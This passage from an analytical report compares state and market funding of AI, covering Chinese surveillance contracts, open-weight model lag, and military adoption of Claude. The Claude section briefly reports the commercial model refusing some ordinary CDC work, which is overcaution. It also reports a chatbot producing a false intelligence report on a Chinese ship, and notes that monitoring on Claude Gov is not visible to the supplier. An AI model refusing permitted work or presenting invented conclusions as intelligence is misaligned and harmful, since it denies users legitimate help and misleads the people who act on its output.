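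There is also disagreement about repeat winners. Critics call firms that live on SBIR awards "SBIR mills", and Howell and colleagues treat the extra awards that followed specified wins as a fault. The National Academies' *Experienced SBIR/STTR Firms* (2026) defends these firms. Between 2012 and 2018, firms with more than 50 recent first-phase awards turned about 60% of such awards into second-phase ones, compared with 45 to 50% for other firms. A mill would also be good at winning further awards, so this gap does little to answer the critics. The committee's finding that experienced firms were more likely to achieve some innovation outcomes is a better defence. But better firms may simply win more awards, and only a comparison like the one between narrow winners and losers can separate that from the effect of the awards.

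The Air Force still uses the specified route. AFWERX, its innovation office, scheduled two "Specific Topic" calls for proposals to open on 2 December. In spring 2026 it was also preparing for changes under a new law, the Small Business Innovation and Economic Security Act (AFWERX, 2026). The Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) reports 1,049 contracts worth $1.4 billion in fiscal year 2025, and 438 follow-on deals worth $8.1 billion. The follow-on figure can't be used to judge whether open or specified awards work better, because it combines the two and has no comparison group.

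### Police contracts and surveillance data

A government can also give firms data that is hard to buy. Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2022), in *Data-intensive Innovation and the State*, examined whether Chinese facial-recognition companies developed more commercial software after police contracts gave them access to surveillance video. The contracts date from 2013 to 2019, before large language models. The buyers were police forces and other public security agencies, so this is a case of a state buying AI from private firms for security purposes, not of military direction.

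Facial-recognition software is trained on large numbers of images of the same faces from different angles, and Chinese police have far more of these than any shop or bank. In August 2018, for example, a police department in Heilongjiang province contracted for a system that could store and analyse at least 30 million facial images. A firm that trains its software on such data can reuse what it has learned in commercial products, such as one that tracks customers around a shop. Police work could therefore help a firm's commercial business by providing data that serves both, or hurt it by taking engineers away.

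The economists identified 7,837 facial-recognition firms, of which 1,095 had at least one government contract. They called a firm's first police contract "data-rich" if it came from a prefecture (an administrative area around a city) with more high-resolution cameras per person than the median, and "data-scarce" if it came from one with fewer. They counted new software in the records of the ministry where Chinese firms must register it, and trained a neural network to sort it by intended customer.

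Comparing firms before and after a contract isn't enough, since all AI firms were growing. Comparing firms that had a contract with firms that did not yet have one removes the general growth, but still mixes the effect of data with the money, reputation and political connections that a police contract may bring. Beraja and colleagues therefore took a third difference, between data-rich and data-scarce contracts:

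effect of data = (growth after a data-rich contract) − (growth after a data-scarce contract).

Three years after a data-scarce contract, a firm had about 5.8 more commercial products than its starting level and the general trend would predict. After a data-rich contract, it had about 7.7 more. The difference of 1.9 products (95% interval about 0.8 to 2.9) is the estimated effect of the extra data, and equals 20.2% of what these firms had produced before their contracts. Data-rich contracts also led to 2.9 more products for government customers, an increase of 51.9%.

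The growth of 5.8 products is harder to interpret. If police contracts caused all of it, then the contract itself raised commercial software output about three times as much as the extra data did. But firms may have won contracts because they were about to grow anyway, and comparing data-rich with data-scarce contracts doesn't correct for this. The estimate for data is therefore more reliable than the estimate for contracts as a whole.

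Firms with data-rich contracts were older and had produced more software before winning them, but they had not been growing faster. Controlling for the firms' earlier output and funding, contract size and local wealth hardly changed the result. It also held without contracts from Beijing and Shanghai, and without contracts from firms' home provinces, where political connections are likely to matter most. State subsidies and venture funds supported the industry too, but they would distort the result only if they favoured firms with data-rich contracts after those contracts began.

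The study's measurements are weaker than its comparison. Beraja and colleagues observed how many cameras the local government had bought, but not what data each firm received. The neural network identified the intended customer correctly only about 72% of the time, although the result held when they counted only the products classified with the most confidence. Product counts are also a poor measure of quality, but releases of video-based facial recognition, the most demanding kind, increased too, which suggests that firms weren't just registering trivial variations.

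Firms with access to government data may also become hard to compete with. The economists warn that giving data to selected companies could discourage others from entering the market and slow the industry's overall growth.

### Unrest and police purchases

More commercial software is a benefit by most economic measures, but the police bought facial recognition for other reasons. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023), a companion study using the same company and contract records, examines why they bought it and whether it worked.

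They matched the contracts to 9,267 protests, political demands and threats reported in the news between 2014 and 2020. When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation (a measure of typical variation), police purchases of AI rose by 0.20 standard deviations in the next quarter. To test whether unrest caused the purchases, the economists used the weather, which affects whether people gather in the streets but has no obvious connection with police budgets. Unrest predicted from the weather had a larger effect, of 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations.

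The effect of the purchases on unrest was harder to measure, because police buy most where they expect trouble. The economists therefore looked at days when the weather favoured protest, and found that it led to less unrest where police already had more AI. An increase of one standard deviation in police AI reduced the weather's effect by about a quarter, and AI combined with more cameras reduced it by about half. AI bought by schools, hospitals and banks had no such effect, so the result probably doesn't just reflect well-run places buying more technology. The estimate for police AI alone is imprecise, and in two of its four versions it is not statistically significant at the 5% level.

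Firms that won their first police contract after a period of high unrest produced about 10 more software products over the next two years, an increase of 48.6%. About half the additional products were for commercial customers. These firms also became more likely to start exporting, and there was no sign that firms without contracts were harmed. Beraja and colleagues conclude that AI and autocracy can reinforce each other: unrest leads to purchases, purchases pay for better AI, and better AI makes unrest less likely. They don't claim that China's political stability rests mainly on AI, or that its AI industry rests mainly on repression.

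This makes it difficult to count the Chinese case as a success for state purchasing. Someone comparing only growth and technical progress would count the extra commercial software as a benefit. Someone who also considered misuse would have to include the protests that didn't happen, which a Chinese police chief would see as a benefit and a would-be protester as a harm. The commercial gain is also hard to separate from the surveillance, because the valuable input was video of people who had not agreed to provide it. A democratic government that wanted a similar effect might do better with satellite images or carefully protected health records, which Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman mention as other kinds of data held mostly by states.

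### Specifying products and supplying data

The American and Chinese results appear to conflict. The Heilongjiang police and the Air Force both specified what they wanted, the police in some detail. Firms with contracts like those of the Heilongjiang police went on to produce more commercial software, while the firms the Air Force chose gained little except further awards.

The most likely explanation is that the police wanted something close to what shops and banks wanted, while few buyers outside an air force need a substitute for silver paint on aircraft. Specifying a product probably does less harm when it has many other potential buyers. The Chinese police also gave firms data they could reuse, whereas the Air Force offered money and the possibility of becoming a customer. Neither study tests this explanation directly. The Chinese study compares contracts that provided more data with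 those that provided less, so we can't tell from it whether the firms would have done better if the police had let them propose the product.

On this evidence, a state can speed up commercial AI by supplying data and demand, but tends to do worse when it narrowly specifies a product that only it will buy. Private firms in both countries decided how to use what they gained from the contracts, so the findings support the state acting as a customer or supplier within a market. They are much weaker evidence about military direction, in which the state would also decide how firms use their own money and staff.

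It is also uncertain how far these studies apply to current AI. Most of the Air Force awards had nothing to do with AI, and facial recognition depended on data that police happened to collect. Large language models learn mostly from text and computer code, which laboratories can gather without police help, so government data probably matters less for chatbots. It may matter more for systems that recognise radar signals or damaged runways. A $50,000 award won't change the plans of the largest AI companies, but it could matter to a start-up adapting one of their models for an aircraft maintenance crew.

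## The record at the AI frontier: American private capital and Chinese state support

The largest American AI companies get most of their money from customers and investors. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta fund data centres mainly from the profits of older businesses, such as online advertising and software, and their managers decide how much to spend. OpenAI and Anthropic had no older business, so they sold shares to venture capital funds and larger technology companies. Venture funds expect many of their start-ups to fail and a few to earn enough to cover the losses, so they can back a laboratory that may not make a profit for years.

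Stock-market investors affect how much a company can spend on AI, though they don't choose which models it trains. If a company's share price falls whenever it announces another data centre, its managers have reason to build fewer. The share price depends heavily on forecasts, because most of the revenue that would justify the spending has yet to arrive. *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes American capital as closely tied to the expectation that AI will raise productivity.

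### Where Chinese AI money comes from

The Chinese state supplies a much larger share of the money. Bank of America projected that China's AI capital spending would reach 600–700 billion yuan in 2025, according to Meta-Guide, a secondary source. Up to 400 billion of that would come from government and about 172 billion from internet companies. At roughly seven yuan to the dollar, the total is $85–100 billion, less than a quarter of what the four American companies spent that year. The split is approximate because Chinese government spending is often hard to separate from company spending.

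State money takes several forms. Government venture capital funds, often called guidance funds, buy shares in companies. State-owned banks lend to industries the government favours, and some also invest in the guidance funds. The state sometimes buys a small stake mainly for influence. In 2021, a fund linked to China's internet regulator bought 1% of a subsidiary of ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and gained the right to appoint one of the subsidiary's three directors.

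Even so, most of China's leading models have come from private firms. Its best public model in late 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was made by Moonshot, a Beijing-based start-up (Shen, 2026, *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*). It overtook Chinese rivals including DeepSeek and the phone maker Xiaomi (Franzen, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*). DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund. Z.ai, another leading developer, is less purely private because it took money from state-backed funds in Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu in 2025.

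China is therefore a mixed case. Officials have a large say over chip factories, data centres and which industries get cheap money, while private managers mostly decide which models to train and who to sell them to. Those managers have less freedom than American ones. Carlos Perez of the security firm TrustedSec told The Cipher Brief that Alibaba and Tencent operate under significant government oversight and legal obligations. The state can also call on civilian firms through *military-civil fusion*, its policy of making civilian firms and universities serve military needs and the military serve civilian ones. FPRI (2026), an American think tank, credits this policy with moving commercial techniques into military purchases. But the state seems to fund AI mostly for industrial and local aims, so China's progress at the frontier is weak evidence about the effects of military direction.

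### Officials as venture capitalists

In *Government as Venture Capitalists in AI*, Beraja, Peng and colleagues (2024) identified 1,863 Chinese government guidance funds with total capital of $912 billion by mid-2023. Between 2000 and 2023, the funds invested $184 billion in 9,623 AI firms. By comparison, Chinese government bodies buy about $5.6 billion of AI a year.

The $184 billion is about a quarter of what the four American companies plan to spend in 2026 alone, and much of it went to firms far from the frontier. The economists identified AI firms by searching business descriptions for keywords such as "big data", "robotics" and "automation", as well as "machine learning". AI accounted for 23% of the money the government funds invested, only slightly more than its 21% share of the money private venture funds invested in Chinese firms.

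In a typical guidance fund, a government agency makes the investment decisions and keeps a veto. The money comes from taxes, land sales, and partners that are often state-owned companies or state-run banks. But officials don't pick most of the firms themselves, because nearly three-quarters of the money goes into other funds first, and some of those invest in further funds. Finding out who received the money meant looking through as many as four layers of ownership.

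Many of the government funds must invest locally, which is useful in China because restrictions on moving between regions keep some entrepreneurs away from the coastal cities where private funds cluster, and some poorer provinces have almost no private venture capital. Government funds are spread much more evenly. Local investors also seem to choose better. AI firms with a hometown fund among their investors had much the same record beforehand as other funded firms, but produced significantly more software by 2023. Hayek would have expected this, but it doesn't support state ownership, because private hometown funds had the same advantage.

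Government funds backed firms with weaker records than private funds did. When they received funding, privately backed firms had on average produced three times as much AI software as government-backed firms. By the end of 2023, the government-backed firms had increased their output by about 500%, growing faster than the privately backed firms.

That comparison makes the government funds look better than they should, because it is easier to grow quickly from a low base. If a government-backed firm starts with one product and a privately backed firm with three, the government-backed firm has to grow by 500% to reach six products, while the other only has to double its output. The privately backed firms did end up with more software in total.

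Private investors often followed the government. Of the 4,115 AI firms that took money from both government and private funds, about 71% took the government's money first. Private investment was much more likely to follow when a government fund had chosen the firm directly than when the money had come through another fund, especially if the firm had produced little software. Beraja and colleagues think private investors treat the government's choice of a firm as evidence that the firm fits its plans.

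The study suggests crowding in but doesn't establish it. The Air Force study could compare narrow winners with narrow losers, whereas this one mostly records who invested when, and private investors might have backed the same firms a year later anyway. Some may also have invested for the connections, since a firm partly owned by a government may get contracts and protection. The economists accept that corruption may explain some of the private money.

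They also argue that the growth of government-backed firms is hard to reconcile with the view that officials simply waste money. This seems right, but their sources lean towards high-profile and successful deals, and they again count software products without measuring quality. They ask for more evidence on whether the innovation was worth the cost. It might be fairer to compare the results with what else a government could do with the money. Cheng, Xu and Yang, in *The Rise of Government Venture Capital in China*, ask whether such funds could replace direct subsidies, which they describe as diffuse and poorly screened.

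### Measuring the gap

Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, making it an open-weight model. The best American models are *closed*, meaning customers can use them only through the developer or its partners. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap between the two in days, by finding when a public closed model first reached an open-weight model's score on an index of general benchmarks (standard tests of AI models).

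Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days before Raschka's calculation on 3 December. The leader, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot released Kimi's weights, and it had since grown to 93 because on this measure it increases by a day every day until somebody releases a better open-weight model. An average is therefore more informative than the lag on a single date. The research group Epoch AI, using its own general index, puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months.

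The gap is wider on tests that developers can't see in advance. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong from around spring 2026, used 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on those with public questions, but eight to ten months on those with private ones. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, so the longer estimate is probably closer to the truth, though it comes from only eight benchmarks.

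The gap is also wider in cybersecurity. In October 2026 the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's cyber index, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, was six to seven months behind the best closed models, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. It scored 160, between closed models from March (157) and April (162), while the best closed models scored 171. Mantell and Stewart (2026) warn in *The Epoch Brief* that some of the scores come from only a few tests. The comparison also predates the release of Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights. In July the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had estimated a cyber lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025, according to its *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

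| Estimate | Type of test | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, 3 December 2026 | General benchmarks | 93 days |
| Epoch AI, average since January 2026 | General benchmarks | 4 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private benchmarks | 8–10 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cybersecurity | 4–7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6–7 months |

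All these figures compare open-weight models with closed ones, and they describe the gap between China and the United States only because the best public Chinese model is open-weight. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind the closed frontier in Raschka's calculation, almost twice as far as Kimi. A developer's nationality is therefore a poor predictor of how far behind an open-weight model will be.

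Scores can be close even when a model is months behind. Willison (2026) reports in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that when Moonshot announced the model in October, the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave it 55 points on its main index. That put it ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (53) and behind only Claude Opus 5.5 (58). Models may differ more on ordinary work. Mantell and Stewart report that when Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, the closed models did best on well-defined tasks such as coding, while the open-weight models struggled even with those.

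The lag has been fairly stable since early 2025. In Raschka's data, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind when it came out in January 2025, and Moonshot's Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in July 2026. Epoch AI earlier estimated the average lag at three months and now estimates it at four. Open-weight models had caught up a great deal before 2025. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, combined several benchmarks into one score. Meta's Llama-2 scored 39.9, against 75.7 for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, but by December 2024 DeepSeek V3 almost matched GPT-4o, with 94.1 against 95.5.

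A stable lag has an interesting consequence for the crossover model. If the leader's capability is exp(gt), a follower that stays three months behind has

exp(g(t − 0.25)).

Both grow at rate g. With g = 0.5, the follower always has about 88% of the leader's capability. The recent record therefore gives little reason to think that American funding produces faster growth than the Chinese mixture. American companies have kept a lead, which could be due to an earlier start. But the follower's growth may also depend on the leader's, in which case the follower would slow down if the leader did.

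### Other explanations for the gap

American export controls are an obvious possible cause of the gap. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, and about 72% of the world's new AI computing power since then has gone to the United States and 10% to China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. American companies also have far more money to spend on chips, so the controls can't account for all of that difference. To the extent that the controls cause the gap, it reflects a decision by the American state rather than an advantage of markets.

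Copying, by contrast, narrows the gap. A developer can train its model on a stronger model's answers, a technique called *distillation*, and avoid many expensive experiments. Lambert (2026), in *My Bets on Open Models, Mid-2026*, is surprised that the closed models' lead on benchmarks did not grow, given their developers' much greater computing power. He thinks that distillation helps Chinese laboratories, which also pay slightly more attention to benchmark scores. Even without copying answers, a follower would benefit from seeing which approaches had worked. China's small lag therefore shows that it can keep up cheaply, but not that it could lead on the same budget.

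Talent is harder to assess. Many researchers at American laboratories took their first degrees in China, and their decisions to move depended on visas, universities and family as well as pay. If they had stayed in China, the gap would probably be smaller, but the estimates in the table don't show by how much.

All these estimates leave out unreleased systems. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. Perez told The Cipher Brief that China also has models outsiders can't examine, so the real gap could be smaller or larger than it looks. A company that tests a finished model for three months before release will seem three months behind one that releases immediately, even if their models are equally advanced.

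Because so many factors affect the gap in different directions, its size is very weak evidence about which country allocates its money better. The leading laboratories in both countries also sell mainly to civilian customers, so comparing them is closer to comparing two kinds of market, one with much more state support than the other, than to comparing market allocation with military direction.

### Waste on each side

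Critics of the American boom make two complaints that are easy to confuse. The first is that AI shares are in a bubble, priced higher than future profits could justify. If share prices fell, the losses would fall mostly on investors who bought late, and the data centres would still be there. The second is that companies are building more data centres than customers will pay for, which would waste chips, electricity and labour whatever happened to share prices.

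The four largest companies plan to spend roughly $730 billion in 2026. If all of it went on equipment that lasted six years, they would need to earn about $122 billion a year from that equipment, after running costs, to get their money back. The true figure for AI is lower, because some of the money pays for warehouses and for buildings that last for decades. But each further year of spending at this level adds a similar amount to what they need to earn annually.

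Cheap competition could make those earnings harder to achieve. According to Willison, Kimi K3.1 Pro costs $2 per million input tokens (the fragments of words that models process) and $10 per million output tokens, the same as OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and half the price of Claude Opus 5.5. Other companies can also run it and try to undercut Moonshot. If an open-weight model catches up after three months, the developer of a closed model has about three months to charge extra for being ahead.

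This probably overstates the danger. Lambert thinks closed models are robust in unfamiliar situations, a quality that benchmarks measure badly and customers may well pay for. He also thinks the long-term contest depends more on economics than on ability, which fits the theory section's argument about reinvested revenue. If customers stop paying for the best models, progress at the frontier may slow in the United States, and also in China if Chinese laboratories depend on copying American models.

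In China, the main worry is that officials choose investments badly or dishonestly. Local governments set up an average of 238 venture funds a year between 2013 and 2018, partly because officials were competing with each other, according to Beraja and colleagues. From 2019 the average fell to 115 a year, as the economy slowed and regulators tightened the rules. A requirement to invest locally may lead several provinces to pay for the same thing, and it gives officials a chance to enrich themselves. In 2022 Chinese investigators opened corruption cases against several managers of the national chip fund.

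Overbuilding happens in China as well. CSIS argues that Chinese industrial policy creates real productive capacity while holding down the value of individual firms. State-supported rivals may, for example, drive prices down until hardly anyone makes a profit. Customers gain, but private investors have less reason to invest. CSIS adds that access to American capital markets partly offsets this, so some of the private money behind Chinese technology is American.

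The two countries also differ in who bears the losses from bad investments and how soon those losses become visible. An American company that overbuilds has to report lower profits within a few years, and its shareholders bear most of the loss. A Chinese local government can keep a failing firm going to protect jobs or reputations, as Kornai's account of soft budgets predicts, and four layers of funds make the loss hard to trace. This is a reason to expect Chinese waste to last longer, but not necessarily to be larger. Nobody seems to have measured waste per dollar in both countries on the same basis. Chinese laboratories have stayed within months of the frontier on much smaller budgets, which is hard to explain if most of the money was wasted, though copying has helped them achieve more with each yuan.

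### A study that credits government and the military

"Pathways to Technological Hegemony", a recent study by Amâncio Jorge de Oliveira, Janina Onuki and Rodrigo Pedrosa Lyra of two Brazilian universities, reaches a much more confident conclusion about what put both countries ahead. It argues that government investment and military integration are "the most decisive factors" for AI leadership. Inkstick's *Deep Dive*, a magazine article about the study, reports that a thriving private sector was neither essential nor decisive on its own. If that were right, it would strongly support military direction.

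The study uses *qualitative comparative analysis*, a method for finding patterns among a fairly small number of cases. The researchers give each case a yes or no for the outcome and for each condition that might explain it. They then ask whether a condition is necessary (every case with the outcome has it) and whether it is sufficient (every case that has it also has the outcome). The usual scores for a condition X are

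necessity = cases with both X and the outcome ÷ cases with the outcome

sufficiency = cases with both X and the outcome ÷ cases with X.

A score of 1 is perfect. Oliveira, Onuki and Lyra applied the method to two cases, the United States and China, using five conditions: regulation, government investment, private-sector dynamism, military integration and dependence on foreign semiconductors. Because there were only two cases and both had the outcome, the formulas allow only three results.

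| Who has the condition | Necessity | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Both countries | 2 ÷ 2 = 1 | 2 ÷ 2 = 1 |
| One country | 1 ÷ 2 = 0.5 | 1 ÷ 1 = 1 |
| Neither country | 0 ÷ 2 = 0 | Undefined |

Any condition that both countries share gets a perfect score. Both have nuclear weapons and more than 300 million people, and either fact would look as decisive as government investment. Sufficiency is 1 for every condition that either country has, because both countries in the study reached the frontier. Five yes-or-no conditions also allow 32 combinations, and two countries can show at most two of them.

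The result depends on a few yes-or-no judgements. On the standard test, a dynamic private sector can fail to be necessary only if at least one country, presumably China, is marked as lacking one. But China has Moonshot, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent. Changing that entry to "yes" would make a dynamic private sector as decisive as military integration.

A "yes" for government investment also covers very different situations. In China, the state may have paid for more than half of AI capital spending in 2025. In the United States, the four largest companies plan to spend about 27 times what the Pentagon's base budget requests for AI and autonomy. The semiconductor condition is similarly coarse. According to Inkstick, the study classes the United States as dependent because it relies on factories in Taiwan and South Korea, and classes China as less dependent. Yet American companies can buy the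 best chips those factories make, while export controls are meant to stop Chinese companies from doing so.

Oliveira, Onuki and Lyra also point to how quickly China caught up, which they attribute partly to state coordination. American models led Chinese ones by roughly 9% in early 2024 and by under 2% a year later on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers. State coordination may have helped, but private investment and distillation could have produced the same change, and comparing two national totals can't distinguish between these causes.

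The three researchers would like to extend the work to the European Union, Japan and India. Adding them would help most if some had invested heavily and brought AI into their armed forces without reaching the frontier, since only such cases could prove the conclusion wrong. Soviet computing is close to such a case, because it fell behind despite large state investment and close military involvement.

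## How commercial AI reaches the US armed forces

American laboratories build their most capable models for civilian customers, so the armed forces have to get them from outside. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sued the Pentagon in March 2026, and the case produced an unusually precise record of how Claude reached the armed forces. Judge Rita Lin set out the undisputed facts in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). Anthropic supplied much of the technical evidence, and its experience may not be typical.

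### From release to operations

A commercial model needs security approval, a contract, a connection to military data and trained users before anyone should rely on it in an operation. These steps overlapped for Claude because the military first got access to it through other companies.

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In March 2025 the Pentagon started using Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. A special version is useful because the commercial one refuses some government work. In 2025, for example, the commercial model refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, until Anthropic and its partners worked on the problem. The commercial service can detect activity that Anthropic considers harmful and sometimes intervene, whereas the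 monitor on Claude Gov only records risk scores, which Anthropic can't see. Changes like these, made here by the supplier, increase the share of commercial AI capability that the military can use.

The Pentagon's counterintelligence agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months before granting the clearance a company needs to support top-secret work. In June 2025 the government also approved Claude at the highest security levels for cloud services that handle unclassified information. Each new model brings some further delay. Anthropic can't update a deployed Claude model like ordinary software, so it trains a complete replacement, which cloud providers and the Pentagon test before approving it for operations.

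The Pentagon was already using Claude when it signed direct agreements with the frontier laboratories in July 2025. According to the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office's *CDAO Announces Partnerships with Frontier AI Companies* (2025), Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI each received an award with a ceiling of $200 million, which limits spending but does not guarantee any. The money was for "agentic" workflows, in which a model carries out a chain of tasks with little supervision. Even if the Pentagon spent all $800 million, that would be about a thousandth of what Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan to invest in 2026. Contracts of this size can pay for fitting models into military systems, but they give a laboratory little reason to change what it builds.

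Many users reach the models through software the military already has. One example is the Maven Smart System, which gathers battlefield data and helps commanders choose targets. *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (Toh and Mullins, 2026) traces it to a project that began in 2017 with Google as the main industry partner. Google withdrew a year later after thousands of its employees protested, and Palantir took over. Taxpayers funded the platform's development, but Palantir owns it and licenses it to the military. Its tools now include language models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The military had been feeding data into Maven for years before the models were added, which probably saved the laboratories a lot of work.

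US agencies began using commercial AI before they had a common training programme for it. In June 2026, roughly two years after agencies started using Claude, President Trump gave officials 120 days to create an AI curriculum for national security staff. The United States had already used Claude in the attack on Iran that began on 28 February 2026, according to The Wall Street Journal's *U.S. Strikes in Middle East Use Anthropic, Hours After Trump Ban* (2026).

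### How long it takes

The length of the adoption lag depends on which events mark its start and end. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. Microsoft began offering it for top-secret networks on 7 May 2024, but the government still had to accredit it for classified work, as Fortune (2024) reported. Anthropic also released its first Claude model in March 2023. The Pentagon began using Claude "in connection with various military operations" in 2024, according to a court order reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026).

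A more recent case was much faster. Anthropic announced its Mythos model on 7 April 2026, initially for defensive cybersecurity. According to news reports cited in Lin's order, the National Security Agency (NSA), the Pentagon's signals intelligence agency, began deploying it around the middle of that month.

| From | To | Time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's public release, March 2023 | Offer for top-secret networks, May 2024 | 14 months, before accreditation |
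| First Claude model's release, March 2023 | First use in connection with military operations, 2024 | 9 to 21 months |
| First Claude model's release, March 2023 | Use in the Iran war, February 2026 | 35 months |
| Start of Anthropic's vetting for top-secret work | Clearance | 18 months |
| Mythos announcement, April 2026 | Reported NSA deployment, April 2026 | About two weeks |

The 35-month figure overstates the lag, because the Claude models of 2026 were far newer than the first one. The Mythos figure probably understates it, because Anthropic had briefed senior officials before the release, the NSA has many experts of its own, and starting to deploy a model isn't the same as relying on it in an operation. A new supplier probably needs one to two years to reach the armed forces. A new model from an approved supplier may need only months, though there is very little evidence for that estimate.

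The difference matters a lot in the crossover model. With the theory section's invented growth rates, market allocation serves the military better after 5.4 years if the lag is two years, after 3.3 years if it is 14 months, and after about one year if it is three months.

Faster contracting alone would not reduce the lag that far. The Air Force's open competitions saved about four months at the contract stage, but Anthropic's vetting took more than four times that long.

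### Orders to go faster

On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy meant to make the military an "AI-first" force. *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) describes plans for AI to support decisions from campaign planning to "kill chain execution", the steps between finding a target and striking it. Hegseth also ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services. The clause prevents suppliers from forbidding any use the law allows.

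Trump went further on 5 June, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). He told defence and intelligence agencies to give their staff the most advanced models "without delay", and to adapt commercial or open-source AI where they can. Agencies may build their own where security or the mission rules out a commercial product. He also gave them until early October to revise their buying procedures so that they could quickly bring in models from several suppliers. The revisions are also meant to close the gap between what the public and national security staff can use, which officially acknowledges that the staff lag behind.

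NSPM-11 leaves the allocation of AI investment to the market but has the government demand more of its suppliers. Agencies must ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can disable an AI system the military depends on, or materially change it without the government's approval. As far as the law permits, they must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. Agency heads can grant exceptions of up to a year. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) expects these policies to become contract requirements.

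Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the memorandum as a shift in priority from governance to speed. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) criticizes it for supporting civil liberties only in words. Trump did order agencies to test AI systems rigorously, develop standard test methods and plan a test range. He also ordered an update of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons within 90 days. But testing takes time, so an official ordered to move without delay has a reason to test less.

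### Paying for software

Commanders who want AI software may lack the money for it. *The Pentagon's AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem* (Lackey, 2026) explains that they usually buy it with money from operations and maintenance accounts, which also pay for training and repairs. Congress has created a separate fund for software, but it remains a limited pilot. Lackey works for Onebrief, which sells planning software to the military, and acknowledges this commercial interest. His figures come mostly from officials and research institutes, so they deserve more trust than his conclusion that Congress should set money aside for products like Onebrief's.

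The war with Iran drained these accounts. In May the Pentagon's acting comptroller put the war's cost at $29 billion, which the department called incomplete, and CSIS later estimated $34–42 billion. The head of the Navy said his 2026 budget had not allowed for the war, and that the service was cutting exercises, flying hours and training for recruits. On 24 June the White House asked Congress for an extra $87.6 billion, of which $67.1 billion was for defence. That included $21 billion to replace munitions and $17.3 billion for operating costs. The closest item to AI software funding was $5.1 billion for "cybersecurity and autonomy".

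This evidence makes it likely that funding for AI software was squeezed, but does not show by how much. Commanders may have protected the tools they were using in the war and cut something else. The $17.3 billion would also ease pressure on the accounts that pay for software, even without a dedicated budget line. Lackey himself grants that it is fair to ask whether such a line is needed.

He also cites a Reagan Institute report card, according to which privately funded defence technology firms receive less than 1% of Pentagon contract dollars. Most contract money pays for things a software start-up doesn't sell, such as warships, so a small share doesn't prove that officials neglect these firms. The small share could still slow adoption in the long run. Most of the firms depend on government contracts to repay their investors, who will presumably fund fewer of them if the contracts don't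 come.

### Performance in use

Military Times, citing the Washington Post, reports that in the first 24 hours of the war, AI software generated hundreds of strike coordinates and enabled US forces to hit more than 1,000 targets, or about one every 86 seconds. If a person needed half an hour to check each target, 1,000 targets would take 500 hours, or 21 people working around the clock. An air force can assign 21 people to this work, and planners can check many targets before a war starts. But the figures don't include how many targets anyone checked or how many were correct.

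At least one target was badly wrong. In late February a missile hit an Iranian school and killed an estimated 120 children, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. Investigators reportedly found that an analyst's note had gone unread and that separate computer systems did not share information. CNN's sources said the coordinates came from intelligence that nobody had updated to include the school. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) bases its conclusion on accounts from former military officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign.

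These accounts are consistent with each other, and they make a chatbot's error an unlikely cause. AI could still have contributed in another way. If software helps a headquarters strike more targets in a day, people have less time to notice an outdated record about any one of them. It is not known whether that happened here.

The false report about a Chinese ship, mentioned in the first section, was more clearly an AI failure. The CNN report *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) describes the incident, and Schuler summarises how it happened. An analyst at Special Operations Command gave a chatbot intelligence related to the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to turn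 this into a standard intelligence report. Aircraft were already in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board when officials looked at the underlying intelligence and called off the operation.

The second use of AI may have done as much harm as the first. Readers of intelligence reports normally find the format somewhat reassuring, because a person used to have to work through the evidence to produce it. CNN also reported that military organisations use different systems and safety procedures and have no single standard for verifying AI output. The story relies on four unnamed people, and one near miss isn't enough to estimate an error rate, because nobody has published how many sound reports analysts wrote with the same tools.

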